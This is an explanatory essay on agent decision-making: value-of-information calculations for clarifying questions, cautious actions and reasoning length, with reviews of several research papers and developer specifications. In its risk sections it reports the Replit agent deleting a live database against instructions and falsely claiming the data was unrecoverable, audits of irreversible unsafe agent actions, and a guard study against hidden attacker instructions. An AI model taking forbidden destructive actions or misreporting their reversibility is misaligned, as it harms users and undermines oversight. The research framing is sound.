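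A compromise is to use single estimates for the probabilities the agent can estimate well and ranges for the others. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the user wants deletion, can't reach the user, and knows only that the chance of disaster is between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Deleting is worth between −0.2 and 0.7, while archiving is worth 0.55. Archiving could be worse than deleting by at most 0.15, but deleting could be worse than archiving by as much as 0.75, so the agent archives. At 99% confidence, deleting is worth at least 0.88 and archiving about 0.5, so the agent deletes. With this rule, the agent is cautious when the uncertainty matters but can still change its decision when it has good evidence of what the user wants. The rule depends on someone choosing a sensible range.

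### How well models recognise risky actions

Models can usually recognise a dangerous action when asked about it, but they often fail to avoid it when acting as agents. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) asked models questions such as whether a command that erases a computer's files is dangerous, and they passed more than 98% of these tests. Their performance dropped by more than 23% when they had to spot such risks in a record of an agent's work. When they acted as agents themselves, they avoided the risky action in fewer than 26% of cases. These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

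An agent can fail because it doesn't see a risk or because it sees the risk and carries on. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of agents using risky third-party add-ons, counts these failures separately. Better risk detection helps only with the first kind, while the second needs something that blocks the action. *Locating Hidden Failures* suggests that the first kind is common. Its safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk, although it may have noticed one without writing it down.

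A model may compare risks correctly and still not act on the comparison. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked nine recent models what to deal with first in scenes such as a healthy dog standing in five centimetres of water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in. The four human raters always chose the object, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose the person or animal in 31% of its responses. On eight scenes selected because the effect was strong, Qwen3.5-27B always ranked the risks correctly but chose the person or animal 58% of the time.

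Adding a general rule to put people and animals before property made models 19 to 38 percentage points more likely to choose the person or animal. Reminding them of the facts shifted choices toward property by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. This suggests that asking a model to estimate the stakes isn't enough, because the estimate may have little effect on what it does next. However, putting living things first is a reasonable habit, and these scenes are very different from file management.

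A deletion in July 2025 shows that a clear instruction may not be enough either. Fortune reported that a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to make changes without his approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it, so the agent had also misjudged whether the damage was reversible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which protects live data even when an agent misjudges the stakes.

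### Missed and needless warnings

A guard that checks actions before they run can miss dangerous ones or interrupt safe ones. Waghmare and Sufi compared several rules on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. They could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and counted how often each rule would have triggered an approval request in 1,209 runs without an attack.

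| When the guard asks | Attack actions missed | Requests per ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Only for severe actions | 20 of 29 | 0.9 |
| For any action that changes something | 11 of 29 | 1.6 |
| Also when data the agent has read could leak | 0 of 29 | 1.6 |

The last rule catches more attacks with almost no extra approval requests, but it catches all of them only if the guard treats web visits as possible leaks. If the guard treats them as ordinary reading, it misses 11 attacks again. Only about one in ten ordinary runs both succeeded and would have finished without an approval request. People who get this many requests may start approving them without reading. The recordings can't show how real users would have responded, and the attacks came from hostile text, not misunderstandings about what the user wanted.

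Guards work better when they are given the proposed action as well as the screen, since the same screen may offer both "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer". Feng and colleagues found that adding the proposed action to the phone guard CORA's input, at the strictest threshold tested, reduced the share of actions sent for further checks from 19.5% to 14.2%. Loosening the threshold reduced the share to 11.0%, but the rate of harmful actions rose to 1.86%.

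It can still be unclear whether a tap takes effect immediately or opens a confirmation screen. *MobileGrail* (2026) gives examples from Dropbox and notes that the steps can differ even within one app. A guard that waits for a confirmation screen may therefore act too late, while one that stops every uncertain tap will often interrupt the user just before the app would have asked for confirmation anyway.

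### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* gives the example of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. It also tells them to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

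Under the current Model Spec, which OpenAI announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models must still control side effects and report them, but users can now explicitly override this instruction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. Models must also treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, a model that mistook a real task for a test could treat a real loss as zero.

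The new version also gives an example of getting approval once for a series of actions. According to Clubic, before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose a budget of up to $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would benefit the user. The model asks one question instead of one for every booking, and the limits reduce how much a wrong guess can cost.

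Anthropic gives similar advice in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how many people it affects. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, for example by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic also asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for confirmation is most worth the delay.

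Both companies describe how they want models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Neither document puts numbers on losses, so the model still has to judge how serious a mistake would be. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a folder that has a backup today but may not have one by the time anyone notices the folder is gone.

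## When a question is worth asking

An agent can work out what a question is worth before asking it if it has a belief about what the user wants and an estimate of how bad a mistake would be. The folder examples so far have assumed that the user always answers correctly, but a busy user may press the first button or have a different old project in mind. The calculation has to allow for such wrong answers.

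### The calculation in full

For every question it might ask, the agent works out the value of information as before and subtracts the cost of asking:

net value = sum of [P(answer) × V(belief after the answer)] − V(belief now) − cost

V is the expected utility of the best action under a given belief. The agent picks the question with the highest net value. If that value is positive, it asks the question, updates its belief and starts again; otherwise it acts.

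Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the user wants deletion rather than an archive, and the user answers correctly 90% of the time, whichever they want. A reply of "delete" can come from a user who wants deletion and answers correctly (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or from one who wants an archive and answers wrongly (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The agent therefore has an 82% chance of getting this reply, which would make it 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%, confident in deletion. It has an 18% chance of getting the reply "archive", which would leave it at 50%, because a user who wants deletion and answers wrongly (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) is as likely as one who wants an archive and answers correctly (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09).

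| Reply | Probability | Confidence in deletion afterwards | Delete, with a backup | Delete, without a backup | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete" | 82% | 98.8% | 0.98 | −0.23 | 0.51 |
| "Archive" | 18% | 50% | 0 | −49.5 | 0.75 |

With a backup, the agent would delete after the first reply and archive after the second. That averages 0.935, 0.135 more than the 0.8 expected from deleting straight away. Without a backup, it would archive after either reply, because even 98.8% confidence is below the 99.5% that deletion requires. The average is then 0.55, the same as archiving now, so asking adds no value.

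| How often the answer is right | Value with a backup | Value without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 97% | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.135 | 0 |

When the stakes are high, a small drop in the answer's reliability can remove most of a question's value. Without a backup, the answer has to be right more than 95.7% of the time to have any value, and more than 98.6% of the time to outweigh a penalty of 0.3 for asking. A question takes longer to read if it includes the folder's name, a list of its largest files and a warning that deletion is permanent. But if these details raise the answer's reliability from 90% to 99%, its value without a backup rises from zero to 0.34.

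An occasional "not sure" lowers a question's value much less than an occasional wrong answer. If the user gives no useful reply 20% of the time and is always right otherwise, the question keeps 80% of its value, which is 0.36 without a backup.

An agent that wrongly trusts every answer can do worse than one that never asks. If there were no backup, it would delete after every "delete" reply, including the one time in 100 when the user wanted an archive. Its expected utility would be about −0.06 before subtracting the utility lost by asking, compared with 0.55 for archiving immediately.

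Health economists use the same calculation to decide whether a medical study is worth running. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) notes that new data can't be worth more than perfect knowledge of the quantities they measure. The agent can use this limit to rule out some questions without estimating how reliable the user is. With a backup, for example, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.20, so a question that carries a penalty of 0.3 isn't worth asking.

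### Why confidence and uncertainty are not enough

A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes, even when the agent can ask. An agent that asks until it is 95% sure would delete the folder after hearing "delete". If the folder has no backup, deleting it is 0.74 worse on average than archiving it. Basic prediction sets don't account for the stakes either.

A single confidence figure also doesn't show why confidence is low. *Knowing When to Ask* describes agents that rate "ask" on the same scale as their other options. An agent might ask because every option rates low and it has no good way forward, or because it has a good option but rates checking it first even higher. In tests of nine language models on customs codes, which have about 30,000 categories, the share of questions followed by a correct next step rose from 50% for the first kind of question to 74% for the second.

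When the researchers made the answers worse, accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points, but the agents kept asking in nearly the same places. The essay treats this as a strength, because the agents still identified where they needed help. But an agent that detected that the answers had become less reliable should have asked less often, especially where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

Another common method is to choose the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Researchers usually measure uncertainty as *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. An even split between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits. A question's *information gain* is the expected drop in entropy after it is answered.

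Information gain does not depend on what the agent will do with the answer. Suppose the folder agent must also report when it finishes, and the user is equally likely to want the report by email or by chat. Using the wrong channel loses only 0.02. The table compares two questions, assuming the answers are reliable.

| Measure | "Delete or archive?" | "Email or chat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
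| Rise in the probability of the leading guess about both matters | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Value of information, with a backup | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Value of information, without a backup | 0.45 | 0.01 |

An agent that maximises information gain would mistakenly ask about the report first. The measure in the second row leads to the same mistake, because it gives an error about the channel the same weight as an error about the deletion.

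Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value calculation, in which asking has no downside and the only reward is a more certain belief. Information gain is a reasonable substitute for the full calculation when all mistakes are about equally bad or nobody can estimate the payoffs. Otherwise, it may lead the agent to ask the user about minor details.

### Tests on games, diagnoses, flights and shopping

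Dong and colleagues built the value calculation into agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model assigns a percentage to each hypothesis, proposes a few questions and predicts how the user would answer under each hypothesis. It then adds each predicted answer to the conversation and estimates the percentages again. Every question is multiple choice or yes/no, which keeps the number of possible answers small.

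They tested the method on four tasks:

- **Animals:** the agent identifies one of 100 animals by asking yes/no questions. A right answer earns 1.
- **Diagnosis:** the agent identifies one of 15 medical conditions, with real conversations between doctors and patients as the starting point. A right answer earns 10.
- **Flights:** the agent sees a user's choices in five earlier rounds and predicts which of three new flights they will prefer.
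- **Shopping:** the agent buys a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers have removed details such as size and colour from the request.

Because the payoffs differ, another question can be worth asking in one task and not in the other, which changes when the agent stops. Two hand-picked cases illustrate this. In an animal-guessing example with a question cost of 0.05, the value-based agent guessed after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold asked 17 questions and gave the same correct answer, an alpaca. In the diagnosis example, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions and got the answer wrong, while the value-based agent asked 13 and got it right.

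Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided for themselves when to stop, or asked until they passed a confidence threshold. They tried several fixed numbers and thresholds and used the best one at each cost, which favours those agents. The table shows Gemini's combined score on animals and diagnosis.

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
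|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

The method won at the three lower costs and lost at the two higher ones. In the last row, the agent scored below the 0 it would have got by never asking, so its questions did more harm than good. It asked only when it expected to gain, and with accurate estimates it would have come out ahead on average, so it must have overestimated the value of at least some answers.

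Miscalibration is a likely cause. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diagnosis, where a right answer earns ten times as much. When a model's beliefs shift too far after each answer, the next question looks more useful than it is.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The largest lead the paper reports is 1.36 points, at a cost of 0.05, but its appendix gives different scores for the same model, task and cost, which reduce the lead to 0.26.

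The researchers count their method as matching or beating the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but some of the matches are narrow losses. For example, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 on animals and diagnosis, while always using the full allowance of questions scored 14.40. In the shopping task with a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.52, while never asking scored 0.54.

Confidence thresholds did worse in the GPT-4.1 test, where the best of them scored 11.49. But that agent was overconfident. It stopped once its stated confidence reached 90%, yet it was right about only 59% of the animals and 65% of the diagnoses. The appendix includes no threshold above 90%. A higher threshold, or corrected confidence figures, might have closed part of the gap.

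Dong and colleagues call their method "parameter-free" because it doesn't require tuning a threshold for each task, but someone still has to supply the payoffs and the cost of a question. In these tests, the researchers set both, and the agent knew them exactly. Someone who doesn't know whether a question costs 0.05 or 0.20 faces much the same problem as someone choosing a threshold, although a cost is easier to interpret and can stay the same when the task changes.

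The payoffs were also simpler than those in the folder example. Every wrong diagnosis was equally bad, losing the reward but causing no further harm. With payoffs like these, the best action is always to give the most probable answer, so the tests provide little evidence about cases where an agent should choose a safer action than its best guess.

### Counting on later corrections

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent, REVOIR, can also rely on the user to correct a mistake. In their question-answering test, the agent considers five possible meanings of a request, each written as a sentence. A model scores each meaning from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the agent turns the scores into weights that represent how likely it thinks each meaning is.

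The agent then drafts five questions and imagines one reply to each question for each meaning. After each imagined reply, it updates the weights and drafts a response, and a model rates how well that response would serve each kind of user. The agent calculates the value of asking from these ratings. The user can set how many words they are willing to read and write. Messages within those limits carry no penalty, and the penalty for longer ones rises to 1 at twice the limit.

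Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define value of information slightly differently, as the average value after the answer, without subtracting the value of acting now. By their definition, a perfect answer about the folder without a backup is worth 1 instead of 0.45. The decision is the same because they subtract the cost of asking from that figure and compare the result with the value of acting now.

Acting first is worth more when users can correct the agent. Its value is the reward the agent expects immediately plus the reward it expects after a correction, less the trouble of making one. Suppose the folder agent archives the files, and users who wanted deletion can say so. Making a correction reduces the reward by 0.3, as does answering a question. One user in ten is happy immediately, and the other nine get what they want after a correction, so archiving has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 +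 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. Asking first has an expected reward of 0.7, so the agent should archive.

Archiving first only works if users correct the agent when they wanted deletion. If half of those users don't object, archiving first is worth 0.64, and the agent should ask.

In its question-answering test, REVOIR simplifies the chance of a correction to one minus the weight of its leading guess, whatever action it is considering. If an agent is 90% confident that the user wants deletion, this gives a 10% chance of a correction. That is right if the agent deletes, but if it archives, nine in ten users would have something to correct. The shortcut suits answers that follow the leading guess and would fail for an agent that chooses a safer action.

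The test used questions such as "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", a story with several film and television versions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with each method at its most accurate setting. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. "Exchanges" counts both the agent's questions and the user's corrections.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Exchanges, if the user can correct | Score |
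|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| REVOIR with information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |

The differences in score are small, but even an agent that already knew the right answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619. REVOIR's clearest advantage is needing fewer exchanges when the user can correct it. The information-gain version scored slightly higher in that setting, but it took almost twice as many exchanges because it kept trying to reduce uncertainty after its answers had stopped improving.

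This simulation takes computation. At its most accurate setting, REVOIR used about 21,500 tokens per conversation when the first answer was final, compared with 2,600 for an ordinary agent that scored 0.541. An agent that drafted 20 responses at each turn, and asked a question only if enough of the drafts were questions, scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR, but used about 74,000 tokens.

The second test, ADAPT, is closer to planning. An agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the share of preferences that the finished meal satisfies. REVOIR, using Llama 3.1 70B with example users in its prompt, satisfied 59% of preferences for those users and 56% for new ones. A version of the same model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, and REVOIR asked only about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR also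 scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked.

Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, so part of its lead came from seeing what other users had wanted. The paper also reports results from the best of several ways of updating the belief, which may overstate REVOIR's performance. But REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask as they went along.

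Sometimes a good answer makes a clarifying question unnecessary. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned before answering, its direct answers beat every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. For the Santa question, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so covering every meaning was a safe choice, much as archiving is for the folder. But a user who wanted one name might have preferred a short question. An agent also can't cover every meaning when the actions conflict, as with deleting and archiving the same folder.

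### Questions about a tool's settings

An agent can work out what it needs to ask from the settings it must fill in to use a tool. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, give the example of the request "cancel my subscription". The user may have several subscriptions, may want to pause one or end it for good, and may have a particular date in mind. In their system, SAGE-Agent, a model drafts possible tool calls and marks the settings it can't fill in.

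The system gives each draft call a probability. A setting that the request determines counts as 1, a blank with four allowed values counts as 1/4, and a blank that could be anything counts as a tiny number. The system multiplies these to score the draft, then rescales the scores of all the drafts so that they add up to 1. An answer from the user rules out some of the allowed values. Ruling out values can also show that a question is unnecessary. If someone says "call Alex from work" and only one of their two contacts called Alex has a work number, the agent can phone that Alex without asking.

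The method depends less on the model's estimates of its own confidence, but it doesn't use the agent's information about the user. If the folder tool has a setting that can be "delete" or "archive" and the request doesn't say which, the method assigns each a 50% probability, even if the user has deleted every previous project.

SAGE-Agent scores a question by how much it is expected to raise the probability of the best draft. This is the measure in the second row of the earlier table, so it ignores the stakes and can favour "email or chat?" over "delete or archive?". SAGE-Agent penalises repeated questions about the same setting, but not the first. Its thresholds for when to stop asking and act still need tuning.

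Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, a set of tasks with simulated users covering documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. Some requests leave out necessary details, and others are impossible to carry out as written. On the ambiguous tasks, SAGE-Agent's coverage was 7–39% higher than that of other methods, which asked 1.5 to 2.7 times as many questions. A system that ignores the stakes can therefore still help when the main problem is a missing detail. For actions that nobody can undo, a developer could keep SAGE-Agent's probabilities and replace its measure of value with one that includes losses.

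### Training a model to ask

An agent can learn which questions tend to help, instead of calculating the value of every question while it works. Suri and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, with rewards that used their measure of uncertainty. On When2Call, a test of when to use a tool, this raised accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 36.7% to 62.9% for one with 7 billion.

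Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate small model to ask questions on another agent's behalf. After the agent uses a tool, the small model looks at the result and either asks the user something or stays silent. Its reward for a question is:

reward = (log P(true goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(true goal | conversation)) / length of the goal

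The true goal is a written description of what the user wants, and the probabilities come from the small model. Dividing by the goal's length stops longer goals from producing larger rewards. If the answer raises the average probability of each token in the goal from 50% to 60%, the reward is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. Asking nothing gives a reward of zero, so the model does better by not asking than by asking a question whose answer makes the true goal less probable.

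If the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to vague questions, the model learns to ask them. Deng and colleagues therefore had the simulated user give details only when a question was specific and relevant.

They trained the model on shopping requests and tested it on new ones and on airline bookings, which it had not seen in training. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. An untrained model more than four times as large asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. The trained model raised the average success rate of all five agents, but with only 50 airline tasks and 115 shopping tasks, a gain of two or three points can depend on a couple of tasks.

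Whether questions helped depended on how the model that asked them was rewarded. For Qwen3-8B, one of the agents, the success rate was 15.4% without questions and 17.8% when the model was rewarded for increasing the probability of the true goal. The rate was only 13.2% when the model was rewarded for questions that another language model rated highly, and 12.8% when it was rewarded for a high probability of the true goal after the answer, without subtracting the probability before it. This last reward can be high when the goal was already clear, even if the question added nothing.

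Questions could not have helped this agent much more. When the researchers told it everything the user wanted at the start, it succeeded only 18% of the time. Most of its failures came from carrying out the task badly, which clarifying questions can't fix. The stronger agents generally gained more from the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 33.3% to 39.7%.

More questions did not always help. In a test that capped the number of questions, the average success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at a moderate cap, then levelled off or fell as the cap rose further. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that free information can't lower the expected reward of an agent that updates its belief correctly and always picks the best action, as long as asking changes nothing else, but language models don't meet those conditions. Deng and colleagues suggest that extra exchanges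 clutter the conversation and distract the agent, so a question can do harm even when the user doesn't mind answering it.

The training also doesn't measure stakes. Its reward is a form of information gain, so learning how the user wants a report delivered can earn as much reward as learning whether to delete the only copy of a folder. Developers could give more weight to the important parts of the goal, but they would first have to estimate the losses from getting those parts wrong.

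### Where the estimates can mislead

Dong and colleagues' agent and REVOIR both judge a question as if the agent will act immediately after the answer, so they undervalue questions that help only in combination. Suppose there is no backup, and the agent can ask two questions about the folder, such as "delete or archive?" and "will you need these files again?". Each answer is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. One answer alone is worth nothing, as before. But if both answers favour deletion, the agent's confidence reaches 99.86%, which is enough to delete.

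The two answers together are worth 0.26. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1 and the agent asks the second only when the first answer favours deletion, the average penalty is about 0.18, so the plan gains 0.08. An agent that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because five questions with two possible answers each already give 100 sequences of two questions and answers. Treating a few sensible groups of questions as single questions takes less.

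The penalty for asking is also a rough estimate. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, and they acknowledge that this simplifies how people experience mental effort. A tenth question may annoy someone far more than the first, while three questions in one message may be less trouble than three separate interruptions. If the burden grows with each question, an agent that treats it as fixed will ask too many. The calculation works with any penalty function, but someone has to find out how much questions burden real users.

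The belief causes a more serious problem because the model that forms it also predicts the user's answers and often judges the results. Suppose the folder agent is 99.9% confident that the user wants deletion, and there is no backup. It expects 0.90 from deleting, so a perfect answer seems to be worth only 0.10, and it won't ask if asking lowers the payoff by 0.3. If users in this situation want deletion only 90% of the time, deleting is actually worth −9.1, and a reliable answer would have raised that to 1. An overconfident agent therefore assigns little value to the questions it most needs to ask. If it has overlooked a possibility, the answers it predicts won't include that possibility either.

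REVOIR's tests partly address this, because the simulated users in the question-answering test ran on a different model from the agent and followed different instructions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried users who brushed off questions at least 20% of the time with replies such as "just go with your best guess". REVOIR still performed well, even though it didn't account for such replies. But these users were only unhelpful. They didn't give wrong answers, which are much more dangerous, as the folder example shows.

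The researchers also asked people to read 89 of the conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 cases, but most of those were answers that both accepted. The simulated user had accepted seven of the 15 answers that people rejected, so an agent tested on such users can look better than it is at knowing when to stop asking. Because people were reading finished conversations, the check couldn't show how they would have reacted to being interrupted themselves.

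## How long to think before acting

An agent can value a further step of thinking in much the same way as a question, except that the new information comes from its own computation and not from the user. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for the value of computation, which in words is:

value of computation = sum of [P(belief after the step) × V(belief after the step)] − V(belief now) − cost of the step

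As before, V is the expected utility of the best action under a given belief. The agent keeps taking the step with the highest value until no step has a positive value, then acts.

Thinking can also reveal an action the agent had overlooked. Suppose the folder agent is 90% confident that the user wants deletion, but has so far considered only deleting the folder or leaving it alone. With a little more thought, it would realize that it could archive the folder instead.

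| | Best action before the thought | Best action after it | Value of the thought, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a backup | Delete (0.8) | Delete (0.8) | 0 |
| Without a backup | Leave alone (0) | Archive (0.55) | 0.55 |

With a backup, the agent would delete the folder anyway, so any tokens it spends on the thought are wasted. The thought has no value until L, the loss from a wrong deletion, passes 3.5. Its value then grows with L to 0.55 at L = 9 and stays there, because beyond that point the agent would leave the folder alone rather than risk deleting it.

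The agent doesn't know beforehand that thinking will lead it to archiving. If it expects to find an option this good in 40% of such cases, then thinking is worth 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 when there is no backup. The agent may also be able to use a discovery more than once. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a similar choice, in which a learner spends effort to widen the range of hypotheses it considers and benefits for as long as it keeps using them. If the folder agent has ten such folders to clear, finding the archive option is worth 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 in total.

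### Why exact calculation is impractical

To calculate the value of a thought exactly, the agent has to know which conclusions the thought might lead to and how likely each one is. Often it can only find out by doing the thinking. The value also depends on what the agent would think about next. With five possible lines of thought at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences to compare, so working out how long to think could take far more computation than the original decision. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) face this problem with language models in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, since judging a strategy exactly would mean generating the text it leads to.

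As with questions, a common shortcut is to look only one step ahead. But *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) notes in its review of the theory that part of a thought's value lies in the later thoughts it makes possible. Suppose the agent needs two steps of thinking to find the archive option, each step reduces the net gain by 0.2, and the first step alone wouldn't change what the agent does. Looking one step ahead, the agent values the first step at −0.2 and stops, although the two steps together would have gained 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15.

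Even the one-step value can take too much computation to work out every time, so some systems learn to predict it. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the result of each candidate action and can refine each prediction up to four times. During training, the system measures how much each refinement reduces the prediction's error, and a small component learns to predict the next reduction. The planner continues refining only if the predicted reduction is above a threshold. This avoids the longer calculation, but it measures improvement in the prediction instead of the decision, and a more accurate prediction may not change the planner's choice.

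### Rewarding useful reasoning

De Sabbata and colleagues were among the first to train language models with a reward based on the value of computation. They call the method rational metareasoning, or RaM. It scores a piece of reasoning by how much more probable it makes the right answer, less a charge for its length:

reward = log P(right answer | question, reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × number of tokens

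The first two terms have nearly the same form as the reward that Deng, Li and colleagues used to train a model to ask questions, with reasoning in place of the user's reply. γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.005, reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80% in 100 tokens gets a reward of ln(0.8/0.2) − 0.5, or about 0.89. Reasoning that raises it to 90% but takes 300 tokens gets about 0.

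In each round of training, the model writes four pieces of reasoning for every question. The researchers keep those that score above the average for that question and fine-tune the original model on them. They ran five rounds on up to 4,096 questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They mainly compared their method with STaR, an earlier method that uses a similar loop but selects reasoning only by whether the answer is right.

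| Model | Method | Rescaled accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Prompt with worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RaM | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt with worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RaM | 63.5% | 146 |

RaM used 23% to 32% fewer tokens than STaR. This saving is better supported than its lead in accuracy, which is within the margin of error. RaM also widened the gap in length between the reasoning the models wrote on hard questions and on questions they could already answer without reasoning. With the smaller model, the reasoning on these easy questions was up to 50% shorter.

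### Choosing a mode at the start

A model can also decide how much to think before it begins. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to begin every response with "NoThink" for a quick answer, "Short" for brief reasoning or "Long" for extended reasoning. A correct answer in Long mode always earns a reward of 1. The reward for a correct answer starts at 1.3 in NoThink mode and 1.2 in Short mode, but falls with every token. NoThink therefore earns the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to 3,000, and Long after that.

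With rewards like these, the model tends to settle on one mode, because whichever mode is slightly ahead gets more practice and pulls further ahead. To counter this, the researchers force some responses into each mode early in training, then adjust the learning signal in favour of modes the model has used too little. They also mark an answer wrong if it exceeds its mode's limit (1,024 tokens for NoThink and 3,000 for Short), because the model could otherwise write "Short" and then reason at length.

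On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the trained model got 78.2% right, compared with 79.6% for the original, and used 41% fewer tokens. It used 76% fewer tokens on GSM8K, which consists mostly of easy word problems, and 12% fewer on the much harder AIME competition. To check whether choosing a mode helped, the researchers also trained versions that always used a single mode. On MATH-500, a fixed amount of reasoning would have taken 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy. On AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning, choosing had no clear advantage.

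An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both difficulty levels, and extra tokens didn't help the model solve the puzzles it got wrong. Since longer thinking didn't change the result, the model had nothing to learn from and always ended up using one mode. A model trained only on requests where the user alone knows the answer would probably have the same problem.

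*When2Think* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a model that learns both when and how much to reason. The model used an average of 619 tokens instead of 1,199 on the easiest level of MATH-500 and still got 95.8% right. It used more tokens than before on deliberately altered word problems and gained 6.3 percentage points.

### Forecasting success and cost along the way

A choice made at the start can't account for how the reasoning goes. ZIP-RC, a method from Manvi and colleagues, makes a new forecast at every token of how good the final answer will be and how many tokens remain. A language model's vocabulary includes some entries it never uses for text, and ZIP-RC trains the model to use its outputs for these entries as a grid of probabilities, with one cell for each combination of answer quality and remaining length. The model already computes these outputs whenever it picks the next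 token, so the forecast doesn't require an extra run of the model.

The system can work on several attempts at the same problem in parallel. At each step it decides which attempts to continue, which to drop and whether to start new ones, by estimating:

utility = expected quality of the best attempt − β × [α × total tokens remaining + (1 − α) × tokens remaining in the longest attempt]

The total tokens determine how much computing the attempts need, and the longest attempt determines how long the user waits. α sets the balance between the two, and β sets how much they matter compared with a good answer. To keep the calculation manageable, the system assumes every attempt will run until it finishes or reaches a preset length. It then repeats the calculation at the next step.

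Suppose one attempt has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 50% chance, their errors are independent, and the model can recognise a right answer when it has one. Together they succeed 80% of the time, so the second attempt adds 20 percentage points. A third attempt with a 50% chance would add only 10. That may still be worth 500 more tokens, but probably not 20,000. This is why ZIP-RC forecasts both quality and length, whereas many earlier methods drop attempts based on confidence alone.

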